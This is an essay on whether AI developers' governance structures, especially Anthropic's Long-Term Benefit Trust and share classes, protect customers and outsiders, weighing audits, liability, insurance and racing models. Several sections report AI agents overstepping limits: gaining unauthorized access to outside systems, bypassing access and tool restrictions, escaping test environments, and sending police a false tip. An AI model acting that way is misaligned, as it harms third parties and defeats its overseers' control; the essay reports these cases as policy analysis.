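| An agent stays within its instructions | The customer, and outsiders whose systems it reaches | Whoever holds the logs, imperfectly |
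| The model will not help cause a catastrophe | Mostly people who never bought it | Hardly anyone in advance |

Customers need little protection for ordinary tasks. An insurance company can give two models the same thousand old claims and see which makes fewer mistakes. It also buys again every day, so a developer whose model gets worse may soon lose the business. Vlassopoulos found that reputation makes the nonprofit form unnecessary in this situation.

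Confidential data are harder to protect. A contract can forbid a developer to train models on a customer's files, but the customer cannot see the developer's servers, and if a secret gets out she may never learn how. Hidden flaws make software almost a credence good, because a program can work well for two years before an attacker finds the flaw, and by then nobody may remember which model wrote that part.

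Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, work largely unobserved, like a nursing home aide on the night shift. The customer sees the finished task but seldom reads the hundreds of steps that led to it. She may also be held responsible for the damage if the agent deletes files or breaks into another company's system while working for her.

Contract failure could plausibly affect how much customers pay for data protection, sound code and obedient agents. It gives them much less reason to pay for preventing a catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

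### Why outsiders struggle to check

In 2026 Anthropic had trouble finding out what its own models had done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

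Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, staff assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator, discovered that the search had missed some transcripts. They then found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

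A customer could not have done this. If each incident filled one transcript, someone who read a million of the 481 million at random would have had less than a 1 percent chance of seeing any of them. Even Anthropic had to rely on one of its own models for most of the reading. The fourth incident also supports outside evaluation, since it came to light while Anthropic was preparing to show its records to someone else.

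Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers cases that the company considers much less severe. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own tools. It also submitted sensitive forms on real websites. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), in one case Claude gave a police department a false tip about a homicide, writing, "I may have information regarding this case."

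Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". That may well be right, but readers cannot check, because the company withheld the organizations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Such reports are also hard to compare between developers. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of records and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that never searched, just as an Australian childcare center that reports incidents honestly can look less safe than its neighbors. Checking is also getting harder for everyone. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

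### Who controls Anthropic

Hwang and Lund open their essay with Anthropic as an example of nonprofit enterprise. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about AI safety founded Anthropic in 2021. The company is for-profit, and only the body that chooses most of its directors has no financial stake in its profits.

That body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* introduced it in 2023 as five "financially disinterested" people with power to select and remove a growing part of the board, eventually a majority. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so the trustees manage it to achieve a purpose and not to benefit particular people (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority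 of the shares (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees as of October:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve
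- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard

The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic (2026) stressed, when it announced Bernanke's appointment, that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. But a trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its management, even without owning shares. This does not show that Cuéllar was lenient as a trustee.

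Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public that autumn. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for the sale, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
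| F | The seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders' 50.1 percent voting control and the employees' shares were new. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employees' votes would break ties on some corporate issues.

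The trust may choose four of the seven directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss business magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. But according to loops, one of the trust's four board seats was still vacant in early October, after a director resigned in May. Because the trust had not filled the seat, its appointees were only three of six directors, short of a majority, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

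The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. That status exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and the company used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust was meant to keep the board independent of management, but its power released the company from a rule with much the same aim. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both come from the trust's side of the board.

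It matters a great deal who can abolish these powers. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust under unpublished terms. Before the stock sale, loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let stockholders do this, and guessed that the mechanism was in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who attacked OpenAI's restructuring as thezvi, read the registration statement and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

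If he is right, many of the people who can remove the constraint would profit from removing it. They might still keep it, since they are also the people most likely to have joined for the mission. But in the running example, a founder breaks her promise once she sees more than a 20 percent chance of escaping the limit, and Anthropic's customers have no good way to estimate that chance.

### Control without a limit on profit

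This structure does not limit what investors may earn. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). They closed the first day 17 percent above the offering price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Shareholders can take their gains by selling, even if the company never pays a dividend.

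In October Anthropic also said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a fund for philanthropy and perhaps for people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lost their jobs. The gift is large, but it would do little to deter owners from cutting corners. If every shareholder gave up 5 percent, an owner in the running example would gain 19 instead of 20 from cutting corners, which is still more than the 12 she loses in conscience or reputation. The gift would have to exceed 40 percent to deter her.

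A control constraint works differently because it depends on a director finding out what an executive did. Suppose an executive with shares gains 20 by cutting corners and loses 12. She comes out 8 ahead, so she cuts them. A director with no shares gains nothing from this and would want honest service if his conscience troubled him at all. If he would dismiss her on finding out, and she would lose 40 by losing her job, she stays honest only when the chance of discovery is above 20 percent.

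A limit on profit can protect customers even when nobody sees the quality, but Anthropic's form protects them only to the extent that the board can see quality that customers cannot. The board can demand records and question staff, which gives it an advantage over any customer. But part-time directors depend on what staff tell them, and in August Anthropic's own staff were still finding out about an incident from January.

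Money pressures could make the board's job harder. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand but about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. A developer that has to pay for that much computing will find it expensive to hold back a model.

The law scholars Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur go further in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance*, calling such hybrids "governance theatre." They argue that the nonprofit part supplies legitimacy and the for-profit part raises capital, but neither effectively constrains the other. Their evidence comes almost entirely from OpenAI, especially its 2023 board dispute, so it is much less informative about Anthropic, whose trust has not publicly fought with the company's management.

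The success of the stock sale counts somewhat in their favor. Investors who expected the trust to give up large profits would presumably have paid less for the shares. The buyers may have thought the trust would rarely act, or that a careful developer would earn more in the long run. In the first case, the structure would be a weak signal, because a developer that planned to cheat could adopt it at little cost.

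### Why businesses choose a developer

The best surveys of business buyers come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has an interest in the results because it owns part of Anthropic. For *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024), it asked 600 people who make technology decisions at American companies why they had moved to a different model. It reported that 46 percent cited security and safety, 44 percent price, 42 percent performance and 41 percent expanded capabilities.

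Safety came first, but by a margin too small to mean much. The answer "security and safety" also combines two concerns, and a bank that worries about it may be thinking about where its files are stored, not how the model behaves. Neither answer is about who elects the developer's directors. A buyer could care a lot about safety and judge it entirely from contracts, certificates and her own tests.

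Menlo's estimates of market share suggest that something other than form was driving sales. They cover business spending on language models.

| Developer | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |

Anthropic was a benefit corporation throughout and announced the trust in 2023, so customers who cared about form had most of their reasons to choose it from the start. Its share grew as its models improved, especially at programming. Google tripled its share without a comparable constraint, and OpenAI lost share while its nonprofit was still fully in control and investors' returns were capped. Form alone could not have produced these changes, but it may still have had some effect, because news of the trust may have spread slowly.

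General distrust of AI companies does little to explain these choices. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Under contract failure theory, customers must distrust companies in general but make an exception for some developers because of their form. People who distrust the whole industry may just use whichever product works best, or use AI less.

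### The Pentagon dispute

In 2026 Anthropic lost business with one of its largest potential customers because of its commitments. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which also threatened its sales to defense contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic sued, and *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, a Chinese-language report by 杨, described the legal dispute as still open in July.

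Contract failure theory assumes that buyers want the quality they cannot check, but in this case the buyer wanted less of what the developer was promising. A ban on certain uses protects third parties from the customer, so a customer who plans such uses, or wants to keep the option, will pay less for a product that comes with the ban.

Consumers moved the other way, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps within days. Some people evidently chose it because they approved of what Anthropic had done, but the app was free to download, and weeks of headlines would have attracted curious people anyway. Those who did approve were responding to the company's conduct in turning down a powerful customer, and few of them are likely to have known about its Class T stock. Their motives also resembled those of donors more than those of nursing home residents, since most of them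 had little to fear personally from an autonomous weapon.

Form could still have mattered indirectly, by influencing the conduct. The law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg make this argument in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). They call Anthropic a "socially oriented for-profit", meaning that its business is supposed to carry out its mission. OpenAI, since its restructuring, is in their view mainly an "income-generating for-profit" whose earnings can pay for its foundation's charity. OpenAI can therefore present a defense contract as a way to fund cures for diseases, whereas Anthropic has to defend the contract itself as safe.

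The distinction is useful, but one dispute cannot show that it caused the difference. OpenAI also negotiated over safety limits with the Pentagon, as Eldar and Ørberg acknowledge, and its directors must put the mission first on safety questions. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety concerns and might have refused the Pentagon whatever their company's legal form. Eldar and Ørberg offer no evidence that the trustees or their directors made the decision. They note that large enough majorities of stockholders can amend the trust, but they take the standoff as a sign that stockholders would do so only in extreme circumstances, not to direct ordinary business strategy.

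The government's demands were not consistent either. In June, 杨 reports, Anthropic temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models after a dispute with the administration over their cybersecurity. In October, according to IANS, the unintended actions on government websites led to a White House directive that AI firms secure their systems. The government wanted agents that stay within their instructions, but it also wanted to set those instructions itself. Within one year, it had punished a developer for restricting its models and pressed it to control them better.

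### Reputation against capability

Customers with a lot to lose may favor a developer with a reputation for safety. A hospital that lets an agent into its patient records could face lawsuits if the agent misbehaves, and the manager who picked the developer would have to defend the choice, which is easier if the developer is known for caution. Being trusted can also benefit a company like Anthropic more than a nonprofit, because the company's owners keep the surplus in cash. In the running example, a trusted developer that is allowed to pay out profits nets 40, while a distrusted one nets 8. The trusted developer would still net more if its model were worth up to 32 less to buyers than its rival's.

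Safety research may also improve the product. A model that follows instructions closely and indicates when its answers are uncertain is more useful as well as safer. But to the extent that customers notice this in daily use, they are rewarding visible quality, and any developer that achieves it can charge for it, whatever its form.

The evidence that customers choose models by capability is more direct. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but Mowshowitz considers this a slowdown by the company's standards and says it struggled relative to OpenAI. He mainly blames the quality of its models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The trust had just gained its most famous member, but this evidently did not keep customers from buying elsewhere.

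Mowshowitz also blames problems with data retention in Fable. If he is right, customers care about one of the qualities they find hard to check, but they judged it by the product's terms, and Anthropic's constrained form did not reassure them enough to overlook those terms.

Anthropic seems to agree that capability matters most. As Mowshowitz reads its registration statement, the company says it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do much of the work of improving AI. He also thinks the statement plays down both the dangers of the technology and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The statement is written for investors, who may care less about caution than customers do, but a developer that could charge a large premium for being constrained would have good reason to tell them about it.

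Price also matters, though the available figures provide less evidence about it. When two models do a task equally well, a business that runs that task millions of times a month will notice a small difference in price but not a small difference in the risk of a hidden flaw.

To isolate the effect of a developer's form, researchers would have to run an experiment like the B Corp one, which used fish fillets. They could show business buyers the same model, test results and price, and vary only the description of who controls the developer. If buyers were willing to pay more for the constrained developer's model, that would be evidence of contract failure. Sales and downloads can't provide this evidence because they also reflect the models' quality and the companies' recent actions.

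### Audits and disclosure laws as substitutes

If outsiders could verify a developer's promises, customers would have less reason to value its constrained form. Promises about data handling are the easiest to verify, because auditors already examine how software companies store and protect data. Several new laws require disclosure or outside examination of the most advanced models.

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the laws of New York and California. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) covers the first state law to require audits. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) covers the European Union's new powers.

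| Law | In force | Main requirements or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits of large developers |
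| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | The European Commission may evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers |

California's law is mainly about catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A security hole in one customer's program would fall far below those thresholds. The law therefore helps customers least with the failures that would hurt them most directly. The incident reports also go to state officials, so a business choosing between two developers will not see them.

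Reporting deadlines also don't help with incidents that nobody has found. If a developer discovers in August what its model did in January, it can meet the 72-hour deadline even though its report comes seven months after the incident. The whistleblower rules may help more, because employees see things that customers and directors don't.

Penalties under the state laws are small compared with the developers' revenue. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, that would be about $2 billion, enough to deter much carelessness unless the chance of getting caught is tiny.

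The EU's power to test models itself is also the closest of these measures to real verification, but its reach is not yet clear. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped from test environments. But some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers such tests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

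Customers could learn more from Illinois's audits than from a developer's own reports if the results become public and the auditors look at actual records. An auditor who only confirms that a company has a safety plan and follows it learns little about how its agents behave, just as a nursing home inspector who checks only the sprinklers learns little about the care. To learn more, she would need access to transcripts on the scale that Anthropic searched, and would probably have to use AI to read them. Some developers may allow this without a law. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as accepting outside evaluators inside Anthropic, but making other measures to slow the development of the most advanced models depend on the whole industry adopting them.

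Audits can substitute for a limit on profit, but they may make a control constraint more useful. Anthropic's trustees and directors can restrain its executives only if they learn what the executives and models have done, and an auditor who reports to the board can tell them things that management has missed or would prefer not to report.

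## Catastrophic AI risk as harm to people who are not customers

Most of the people whom a careful AI developer protects from a catastrophe are not its customers. Customers who cannot check the developer's claims may therefore trust its legal form completely and still have little reason to pay for that protection.

In the running example so far, the buyer suffers the whole loss of 40 when a founder cuts corners. Suppose instead that the buyer bears a share x of the loss and other people bear the rest. The buyer will then pay a careless for-profit firm 100 − 40x. The firm's founder spends 40 on the service and loses the equivalent of 12 in conscience or reputation, so she nets 48 − 40x. The honest nonprofit founder still nets 20, so she does better than the careless founder only if x is above 0.7.

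| Share of the harm the buyer bears | Price of careless service | For-profit founder nets | Honest nonprofit founder nets | Loss to outsiders from careless service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| 70% | 72 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| 20% | 92 | 40 | 20 | 32 |
| 0% | 100 | 48 | 20 | 40 |

The cutoff is lower for a company like Anthropic, whose owners can take their surplus in cash. If buyers trusted it completely, it would net 40 and beat a careless rival whenever buyers bore more than 20 percent of the harm. Buyers probably bear that much when the harm is a security hole in their own software.

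Customers bear far less of the harm in a catastrophe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt third parties, and gives as an example of the latter a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes. Nobody has bought that model yet, and customers may never be able to. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future frontier models for internal use, which would leave customers no chance to refuse to buy them.

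### Whether AI's users are also its victims

One could object that so many people use AI that its customers and potential victims are largely the same people. If a catastrophe would hurt everyone, customers as a group would bear much of the harm, and x looks high after all.

But each customer decides only about her own purchase. Suppose a careless developer has a billion customers and adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that each of them would count as a loss of $1 million. Each then expects to lose $10,000 and would gladly pay a few hundred dollars to remove the danger. If only one customer switches to a careful developer, however, the careless one loses a billionth of its sales. Even if the danger fell in proportion, her own expected loss would fall by only a thousandth of a cent, although the total for all the customers would fall by $10,000. By contrast, a family that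 moves a grandmother out of a bad nursing home removes her from the danger entirely.

Customers who protect themselves sometimes protect other people too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, mention a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as the people in the cars. Drivers want good brakes for their own sake, and pedestrians benefit. Similarly, a business that insists on an AI agent that stays within its instructions also protects the companies the agent might otherwise break into.

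Customers' demand for safety protects other people only as far as the same precautions serve both groups. A developer can make its agents reliable for paying customers while training its next model too fast to test it properly. Customers may not even get enough protection for themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to competing businesses, which bear the cost of the model's ordinary errors. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, but they bargain over the fee and keep part of the gain, so the developer may invest too little in safety. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, and the developer would be paid for even less of the benefit of preventing those.

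### Being safer and staying in business

A limit on profit may make a developer safer even if no customer rewards it. In the bottom row of the table, buyers bear none of the harm and pay 100 to either founder. The nonprofit founder would still gain only 10 from cutting corners and lose 12, so she serves honestly and spares outsiders a loss of 40.

The honest founder may still go out of business. The for-profit founder nets 48 to her 20 and has more money to expand with. If for-profit rivals compete on price, they can go down to 52 before they would rather close. Honest service costs 60, so she would lose 8 on every customer at that price. In contract failure theory, good conduct helps a firm survive because trust lets it charge a higher price, but here it does not. Someone else would have to cover the 8. Outsiders would benefit from paying it, since they would save 40, but they would have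 to organize first.

The case for safer conduct also depends on what the people in charge care about. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that each choose how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out the business of all three, so each bears some, but not all, of the harm it risks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise distinguishes this situation from ordinary pollution, where the polluter escapes the damage.

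In Gan's formula, a limit on profit that halved both the value of the prize and the value of the business at risk would not change the developer's best speed, because the potential gain and loss would shrink by the same proportion. The limit slows a developer down only if its leaders also care about something the limit does not shrink, such as the lives of strangers. In the running example, the founder cares about those lives as a matter of conscience.

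### Who else might pay for safety

People who are not customers could also support a careful developer if they bear enough of the harm, know which developers are constrained, and can tell whether the constraint works.

| Possible supporter | Bears the harm | Knows the developer's form | Can verify conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | No more than anyone else | Usually | Hardly |
| Employees | No more than anyone else, and many own shares | Yes | Better than any outsider |
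| Governments buying for the public | Much of it, through disaster relief and lost taxes | Yes | If they insist on access |
| Insurers | Up to the limit of the policy | Yes | Partly, as a condition of coverage |
| Investors in the whole economy | Through everything else they own | Yes, if they read the filings | Hardly |

Donors are the closest match to the people Hansmann designed the theory for, since they already pay for benefits to strangers. But their donations are too small. OpenAI stopped relying on them in 2019 because it needed billions of dollars. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses bonds that a company would not have to repay if it met its social goals, which would let investors act partly as donors. According to the chapter, these bonds would probably find few buyers, because only some of the wealthy people and institutions that fund startups are willing to give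 up returns.

Employees are much better informed. They could support a careful developer by working there for less or, as in Francois's theory, by working harder, and they could refuse to work for a careless one. In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described a widening gap between what unreleased models can do and how well anyone can control them. According to Mills, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that these models can be released safely, and some insiders want the companies to stop training new ones. Researchers and other employees told her they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

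Both companies have a body that is supposed to prevent this, and the employees who spoke to Mills presumably know about it. Their fear is some evidence that the constraints do not work well. But worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and the article does not show how common the fear is or compare the two companies. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us," and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

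Employees may not use what they know to press for caution, because many of them own shares, as OpenAI's staff did when they revolted in 2023. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that employees who doubt the warnings can also take better-paid jobs at less careful companies.

Unlike a small customer, a national government buys enough to influence a developer, and it acts for millions of potential victims. It would also pay for much of the damage, since governments rarely refuse to help after a disaster. Yet in the Pentagon dispute the American government used its buying power against a developer's restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that governments may be reluctant to pay for caution partly because they fear that, if they slow their own developers, other countries will not do the same.

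Large investment funds own shares in nearly every company, so they lose when one company harms the others. Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of every company, and a developer adds 20 to its profits by cutting corners in a way that costs others 40. If all the harm falls on companies in the fund's portfolio, the fund gains 1 and loses 2, so it should prefer caution. If three quarters of the harm falls on people instead of companies, the fund loses only 0.5 and should prefer the profit. A fund with equal stakes in all the leading developers also has another reason to prefer caution, because it gains nothing when one of them beats another to the prize. In Gan's model, such an owner would want all three developers to go at the slower pace that maximizes their joint value.

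There is little sign that investors act this way. Venture capitalists also spread their money, but only across startups, and they count on one or two very large successes to cover their losses on the rest, which gives them a reason to encourage risk. Public shareholders in Anthropic could not easily impose caution, because the founders and the trust elect the board. An investor could pay more for shares in a careful company, but a small investor who did so would face the same problem as a customer who switches developers.

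### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability deters harm directly, even if nobody cares whether the developer is a nonprofit. In the running example, the for-profit founder has only 8 to gain, so the threat of a lawsuit from outsiders would deter her just as the threat of one from a cheated buyer would.

A catastrophe may cost more than the company owns, which weakens liability as a deterrent. Suppose the loss of 40 is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing 40,000. A founder whose firm is worth 5,000 can lose no more than that, so she expects liability to cost her 5 and cuts corners to gain 8. The firm would have to be worth at least 8,000, a fifth of the possible damage, for liability to deter her. Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof."

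The owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits, which may make them more careful than this calculation suggests. But Trout cites a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the prospect of losing future profits makes a firm more careful only if it mainly fears being ruined by an accident. In the model, a firm that mainly fears being ruined by weak sales takes even less care. A developer with very large computing bills could easily be in that position.

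Insurance can help by charging the founder every year for the risk of an unlikely disaster. If she has to carry coverage of 10,000, an insurer that can see her cutting corners will charge her 10 more. That exceeds the 8 she gains, so she stops, even though the policy covers only a quarter of the damage. If the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, it will charge both the same, and the premium won't discourage cutting corners. Insurance may then make matters worse, since the founder no longer has to fear losing her own money.

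Trout thinks insurers can do the most good by covering rare disasters that hurt third parties, because customers already put some pressure on firms to prevent accidents that hurt them. A company that could not pay for the damage anyway has no reason to buy this coverage, so he recommends that governments require it, but only for catastrophic risks. Ideally, he thinks, one specialized insurer would cover all the major developers and do safety research for them. He cites a study of drilling companies as evidence that such requirements can improve outcomes. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

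Without a requirement, insurers are withdrawing from AI risks, according to Allen (2026) in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

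In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) had earlier proposed liability rules modeled on those for nuclear power. Developers alone would be liable for the most serious incidents, whether or not they had been negligent, but only up to a limit. The limit would make the risk insurable, but the victims or the government would bear any losses above it. His proposal also covers harm from incidents that could easily have become catastrophes. The very worst catastrophes might leave nobody to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit has to come from smaller accidents.

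Regulation can act before anyone is hurt, and it does not depend on how much the developer owns. It also keeps competitors from undercutting a careful developer. If every seller in the example had to provide honest service, none could afford to charge less than 60, and the honest founder would no longer lose customers to rivals charging 52. Regulators would still have to enforce the rule, and new audit laws are only beginning to give them the means. Enforcement could be easier if developers were nonprofits. A for-profit founder gains 8 by secretly breaking the rule, while a nonprofit founder loses 2, so a nonprofit that regulators failed to inspect would be less likely to break it.

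### Whether one careful developer can change the others

A careful developer might also reduce the risk by influencing its rivals. If it is among the leaders, it can show that a precaution is affordable and ask for stricter rules without seeming to want protection from better competitors. It would then do some good even if its customers never paid it for being careful.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work over time is limited. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns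 day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Gan's model gives some support to both views. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe under different arrangements. The 75 percent in the first row is an assumption taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, not an estimate, so the comparisons between arrangements matter more than the percentages themselves.

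| Arrangement | Months from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 | 75% |
| Two developers race | 28 | 53% |
| Three developers follow a common rule on speed | 69 | 6% |

If every developer also had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk in a race would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, so a shared norm of doing more safety work would be valuable. But developers would respond to the lower danger by racing faster, and the risk would stay far higher than under a common rule on speed. The accord sets no limit on speed and no penalties, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

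One developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them. In Gan's main case, rivals do not react to a small slowdown and only partly match a large one. Rivals would also have to believe that the careful developer will keep its promise. Askell and colleagues list trust between developers among the conditions for cooperation on safety, along with having little to lose if the others cheat. A rival deciding whether to slow down is therefore much like a customer who cannot check what she is buying. A constrained form might reassure it, but only if the constraint is hard to remove.

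Roberto Tallarita, a legal scholar who wrote about Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, doubts that any leading developer has managed this. No contract can specify who should sit on the board in ten years or how directors should weigh safety against business in a crisis. He thinks a developer's commitment will be believable only when outsiders have the power and an incentive to enforce it. The people a catastrophe would hurt have neither. Tallarita warns governments not to rely on companies to regulate themselves.

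A safety-minded developer may add to the danger by joining the race. The table shows a much higher risk with three racing developers than with two, because each has more rivals to beat. This criticism assumes that the newcomer races as hard as the others. A newcomer that held back would add less danger, and could more than offset it by helping to establish a rule that binds everyone.

Anthropic has begun to ask for such rules. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reports that the company delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI. But OpenAI's chief scientist has also proposed limits on the whole industry, and Altman publicly praised the proposal. OpenAI had loosened its own constraints a year earlier, so a developer can evidently want a common rule to bind its rivals even when its own constraints are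 not tight.
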